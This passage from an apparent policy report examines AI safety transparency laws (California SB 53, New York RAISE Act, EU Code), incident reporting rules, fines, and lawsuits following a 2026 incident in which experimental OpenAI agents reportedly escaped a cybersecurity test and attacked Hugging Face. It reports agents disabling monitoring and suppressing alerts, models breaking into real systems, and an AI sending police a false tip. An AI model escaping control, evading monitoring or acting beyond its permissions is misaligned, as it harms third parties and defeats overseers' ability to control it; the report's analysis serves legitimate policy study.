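|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
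| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Three of the governance grade's four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mission. How a company assigns responsibility for risk is graded separately, under safety frameworks. Anthropic's B therefore mostly reflects its reporting channels and unusual corporate structure, and is little evidence of whether its release reviews work.

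The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are true. It also struggles to tell a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices secret. It doesn't grade how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

The ranking changes little without the information-sharing grades. A rough average of the other five areas, calculated from the published letter grades, leaves the top four companies in the same order. Near the bottom, Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai, but their overall scores were already almost equal.

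Openness affects scores in the other areas too, since companies earn credit for publishing a whistleblowing policy and for explaining how they tried to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Current harms is a better test because it is the area that depends most on how models perform. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- there and Meta got a D-, yet Meta finished ahead of both overall. Much of its advantage came from areas where it had published a framework or described its tests.

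Even the current-harms grade measures more than safety, because it includes the companies' military work and their responses to incidents. The index as a whole combines what a company can show about its safety with some evidence of how safe its products are. It is useful for comparing a company that publishes a serious framework with one that publishes nothing, but it is a weak basis for deciding which of two fairly open companies is less likely to cause a disaster.

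Some of the indicators are also questionable. A company gets credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A developer could reasonably refuse to endorse the call and still run careful tests. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see whether an average C came from agreement or from a B and a D.

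### Trust, verification and the case against publication

California chose to require disclosure after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom also convened a group of experts, whose 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended principles based on "trust but verify". SB 53 was an attempt to put those principles into practice.

In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues present the act mainly as a way to produce evidence. Officials can learn from companies' disclosures which practices should become firm rules. On this view, even a framework with weak promises is useful, because lawmakers can see what the company was unwilling to promise.

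The study focuses on choices the act leaves open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. These choices could decide whether the law works. If California accepts a framework that merely mentions each required subject, other companies will have little reason to write more. Michael Chen, who helped write the study, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' confidential summaries.

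The authors describe SB 53 as a first step. For now, the act gives the state many documents but few means of checking them, so the state largely has to trust developers and verify their claims only if something goes wrong.

Some critics think these laws create paperwork without making anyone safer. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's first version in December 2025, she objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law and adopted its revenue threshold for large developers, according to another firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

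The cost of disclosure should be tolerable for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. California lets them put the required information in the system card they would publish anyway, and OpenAI already uses one framework for two jurisdictions. Safety staff's time is scarcer than money, so a common format like the one Delaney and colleagues propose would be worth having if the same few experts have to test a model and write about it for three regulators.

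Publication could also help attackers, for instance by revealing which kinds of misuse a company doesn't monitor. All three sets of rules allow redactions for this reason. Under the Code, officials also receive the sensitive version, so somebody outside the company can check it. But one government office then holds several companies' secrets, and has to protect them as carefully as the companies would.

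The most troubling objection to punishing companies for breaking their promises is that it will teach them to promise less. A lawyer who reads "we will stop training" in a draft framework has an obvious reason to replace it with "we will take appropriate measures". OpenAI's two frameworks fit this pattern, since the firmer promise about halting development is in the document that the company did not designate for legal purposes.

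The Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger limit. Several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or a clear decision-maker. SB 53 may not have caused companies to weaken their promises, because some justified doing so by pointing to competitors who would carry on, and commercial pressure would have existed without the law.

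Lawmakers could set a minimum for what a framework must contain rather than repeal the duty to keep promises, since a firm promise that nobody can enforce is not obviously better than a vague one. The European Code does this in a general way by requiring a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as going beyond best practice, so a signatory that fell well behind its competitors would have to explain why. From January 2027, New York's regulator will be able to write rules for carrying out the RAISE Act. It could use them to specify what describing a safeguard "in detail" means, and to reject a framework that promises only to do whatever the company considers appropriate.

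## Incident reports, investigations and penalties

Developers know months ahead when a framework review or model report is due, but an incident report comes due without warning, often when the company has most to lose by writing it. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that no federal law generally requires American AI developers to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm. State and European laws fill part of that gap.

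### What a company must report

SB 53, in full the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
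4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first and third categories apply only if somebody is hurt. The second also has a high threshold, because a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A thief could copy the weights of the world's most capable model without creating a reportable incident if nobody was hurt. Only the fourth category covers near misses, and the developer is the first to judge whether the deception raised the risk enough to be reportable.

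New York's amended RAISE Act uses much the same definition. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered a critical failure of a developer's controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if either gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Harm to one person can be enough, but a near miss generally doesn't count.

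| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
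| What the public sees | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | No individual reports | No individual reports |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York figures for fines come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* treats the 72-hour deadline as one of the state's main departures from California's law. When the reporting period starts may matter as much as its length. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, according to the wording in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, it can also start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that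 an incident has occurred. A developer in New York therefore has less to gain from delaying its conclusion that there was an incident.

New York requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's summary. California requires the same four things. A report could tell an official that an incident had happened, but the official would need to ask further questions to understand why. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists getting enough information about serious incidents to the government among the tasks California still faces.

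General business laws cover some of what these definitions leave out. Companies listed on an American stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. But the rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and data, so it often wouldn't apply when a company's model breaks into someone else's computers. Every US state also requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, but that duty normally falls on the organisation that held the data, which here would be the victim of the break-in rather than the AI developer.

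### How the Hugging Face incident came out

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. No human had told them to. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

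OpenAI announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This was fairly prompt for a company with no clear legal duty to tell the public, but Hugging Face already knew, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident quiet for long.

In August OpenAI described new restrictions on its research systems, and METR established through its investigation how many agents had taken part. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public learned that number in November from the state's lawsuit.

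Other incidents reached the public through people outside the companies. By mid-September, researchers had identified several more that allegedly involved OpenAI's agents. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private lawsuit against five developers, collects later press reports. On 23 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's AI had tried to breach four more targets, and the BBC reported unauthorised access to an Australian government site. On 12 October, officials disclosed that an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Later that month, Reuters reported that Claude had got past a paywall on vote-count data in Georgia.

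The Philadelphia case became public because officials spoke about it. It is harder to say whether the developer would have announced the others without being asked. None of the four appears to have injured anyone, so SB 53 probably didn't require a report on any of them.

Anthropic was more forthcoming about its own tests. Between 30 July and 9 September it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Its September paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, described the models' behaviour as misaligned and reckless, which is unusually critical for a company's account of its own product. The first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement, so the Hugging Face publicity may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. UK government testers separately reported a further incident.

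Less seems to be public about the other two companies. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one break-in (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed three (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Confirming an incident doesn't give other developers the causes and warning signs they would need to avoid the same mistake.

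### Which deadlines applied

The table below compares the main events with the legal deadlines. The deadlines shown run from 21 July, the latest date OpenAI could have discovered the attack, so any actual deadlines fell earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Late June | OpenAI staff link suspicious activity to the test and let it continue | A "reasonable belief" rule might have started a clock here, but New York's was not yet in force |
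| July | The agents attack Hugging Face, which alerts OpenAI | California's 15 days begin, if the incident qualifies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident | No AI law required a public announcement |
| 26 July | | Last possible day for a report under the EU Code's five-day limit, if it applied |
| 30 July | Anthropic makes its first disclosure | Again, no AI law required a public announcement |
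| 2 August | | The European Commission gains the power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 5 August | | Last possible day for a report to California, if the incident qualified |
| 30 September | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena | OpenAI has to answer or contest it |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | |

OpenAI clearly had a duty under SB 53 to follow its published framework and not to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a duty under California's consumer law not to deceive the public on any subject.

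Whether California law requires OpenAI to report the incident is open to dispute. Nobody appears to have been hurt and there is no sign of a billion dollars in damage, so only the category on deception could apply. OpenAI could argue that its agents broke out of the test without deceiving anyone, or that a hacking test is designed to bring out such behaviour. The state could answer that the test was meant to measure attacks on an assigned target, not evasion of OpenAI's own controls. It would still have to show that the evasion revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

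The agents that suppressed monitoring alerts fit the fourth category better because they were in internal use, not in a test of deception. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI reported either event because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests.

The European duty to report is just as uncertain. The AI Act excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the agents ran on experimental models, so the act may not apply. The damage to Hugging Face would also have to count as one of the act's serious harms. OpenAI signed the Code of Practice and so accepted its five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Meta did not sign, so for a similar incident it would only have to meet the act's looser wording.

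Other duties did not exist in July because New York's law had not taken effect, OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, and Congress had passed no law on AI incidents. Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would require companies to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The bill would cover the gap far more directly than a definition that applies only after there are casualties.

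### California's suit against OpenAI

State officials reacted within weeks. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August, announced in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and on 16 November sued the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls.

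Bonta makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent under the state's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that the company assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ran dangerous models in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped. The second, a kind of claim more often made against polluters, is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it unreasonably interferes with rights the whole public shares.

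The state wants civil penalties, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, measures to remove the nuisance, and a court order changing OpenAI's practices. It also complains that OpenAI answered its investigation's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta said that OpenAI had failed to give details of dozens of other incidents, according to *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026).

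OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. His complaint about fairness has some merit, because models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into other companies. It is weaker as a legal defence, because if every laboratory knew about the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

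The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. One advantage is that the state doesn't have to establish which OpenAI document counts as the company's legal framework under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to provide the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Under deception law, the claim depends on whether the public could rely on that document, not on whether OpenAI designated it for SB 53.

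In a separate dispute that does concern SB 53, the Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. The headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, presents this only as a possible violation. There seems to be no public record of a fine under the act so far.

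The private suit of 12 November uses the same Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, but asks only for court orders. Unlike Bonta, its plaintiffs, who include Public Citizen, are private parties and must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about. A nonprofit may struggle to show that an AI company's tests caused it such a loss.

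### How a false safety promise can break the law

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry it began over the summer. The agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

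The commission has not publicly charged either company over these incidents, and it can issue a subpoena without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Its chairman also helps lead the White House task force that works with the same companies on their voluntary accord. This could give the task force some leverage, but it could also make the commission reluctant to embarrass the companies.

The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. To establish deception, it has to show three things:

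- The company made a statement, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead.
- The customers it might mislead were behaving reasonably.
- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect their decisions about the product.

The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was harmed. In this respect the test is stricter on companies than SB 53's rule on misleading statements, which excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. California's consumer law is similar to the federal one. Its test is whether members of the public were likely to be deceived.

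If a company wrote that monitors run on every cybersecurity test when they did not, the first element would be easy to prove from dated logs. OpenAI has already admitted such a gap, so the argument in its case is likely to be about exactly what it promised. A statement like "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be false. A promise of "robust" monitoring falls between that and a specific claim about every test, and a court would have to decide how an ordinary reader would understand it.

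Materiality may be the hardest part of a federal case. Many people who use ChatGPT to plan a holiday would not cancel their subscription over how OpenAI tests unreleased models, but a bank deciding whether to let OpenAI's agents into its computer systems might care a great deal. The commission would therefore have a stronger case if it found safety promises in sales material for businesses.

A broken promise also does not prove that the original statement was deceptive, because the company may have intended to monitor its tests and failed through incompetence. To win on the promise alone, the government would need evidence that the company had no reasonable basis for the promise when making it, or kept repeating it after learning that it was untrue. Bonta makes the second kind of argument when he alleges that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

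The commission could instead allege an unfair practice, which does not require the company to have made a promise. It would have to show that the practice caused consumers substantial injury, that they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it. Hugging Face's customers could not have avoided an attack they knew nothing about, but the commission would still have to gather evidence of how badly it hurt them.

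States have already applied deception law to more than conventional advertising. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, alleging that they had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Courts have not yet decided how far these claims can go.

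### Whether the fines are large enough

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or roughly $1.5 million an hour. It earned the maximum fine under SB 53, $1 million, in about 40 minutes. That is equivalent to a $5 fine for a person earning $65,000 a year. New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation equals about two hours of revenue. The EU's maximum, 3% of annual revenue, would be $390 million, or 11 days of revenue. OpenAI has grown since 2025, so the fixed American fines are now a smaller share of its revenue.

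An American fine of this size cannot deter a large developer by itself, because even one extra day of sales gained by skipping a test would be worth far more. The fine might still matter to a company worried about its reputation or its relations with regulators, and a state could penalize several violations separately.

The potential penalties in Bonta's suit are much harder to estimate. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation against each defendant, and the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of the 700 attacking agents counted as one, the maximum for the two defendants would be $3.5 million. Headwaters Wire reports that the complaint puts the number of hostile actions at about 17,600, and counting each action would bring the maximum to $88 million. If the court counted a million misled customers, the maximum would be $5 billion.

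Courts rarely impose penalties near the theoretical maximum, but they have imposed large ones for deception. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge counted individual communications as violations. An AI company could therefore face far larger penalties for deception than under the law written for AI companies.

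The Federal Trade Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order forbidding the conduct, often for 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook accepted an order about privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order. A similar order on safety claims would do little to punish an AI developer for what happened in 2026, but it would expose the developer to large penalties for its next false claim.

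Court orders may also influence conduct more than financial penalties do. If a judge ordered OpenAI to prove that a test environment was secure before running a dangerous model in it, the company would have to plan its research around that requirement. The judge would need expert help to tell whether the company had complied, and a badly drafted order could slow useful safety testing as easily as reckless testing.

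### Punishment and candour

A company that expects punishment for its mistakes has a reason to hide them. Much of the evidence in Bonta's suit comes from OpenAI itself. He cites its report on agents that disabled monitoring, its research paper finding that more capable models become harder to supervise, and its admission about 80 losses of control. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

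Current law gives developers a reason not to report incidents fully. A developer that fails to report an incident to California risks a $1 million fine if someone finds out, but a full report may supply evidence for a lawsuit worth many times that amount. SB 53 keeps reports from the public but doesn't guarantee that they will be kept out of lawsuits.

Aviation offers a partial answer. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots distrusted it because the regulator could suspend their licences, so NASA, the space agency, took over collecting the reports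 in 1976.

A pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lesson. If the pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the regulator will generally not impose a fine or suspension, even if it learns of the violation in another way. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or pilots with a recent record of violations.

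This system protects individuals, whereas the AI laws require companies to report. The regulator's separate programme for airlines is a closer model. An airline can avoid a civil penalty if it discloses a violation before the regulator discovers it, stops the violation immediately and carries out an agreed repair.

An AI version could give a developer similar protection for promptly and fully reporting a near miss, and withdraw it if the developer hid something or didn't fix the problem. The body receiving reports would need to be separate from the attorney general and have enough technical knowledge to turn a report into a warning that other companies could use. If Anthropic, Meta and Google had received a useful account of a contained escape at OpenAI in the spring, they might have checked their own test environments sooner.

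There are good reasons to keep the protection narrow. Aviation also has compulsory accident reporting, flight recorders and independent investigators, so an airline can't hide a crash by not reporting it. AI has a comparable outside check only when an incident reaches someone outside the company, as it did at Hugging Face. If a model disables a monitor inside the company, the state may find out only if the company reports it. Protection for candid reports would be most valuable in those cases.

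The two approaches can coexist if the law treats a near miss differently from harm to other people. OpenAI could then have reported its staff's suspicions in late June without fear of a fine. It could still have been fined for the attack on Hugging Face in July, or for any false statement it had made about its safeguards.
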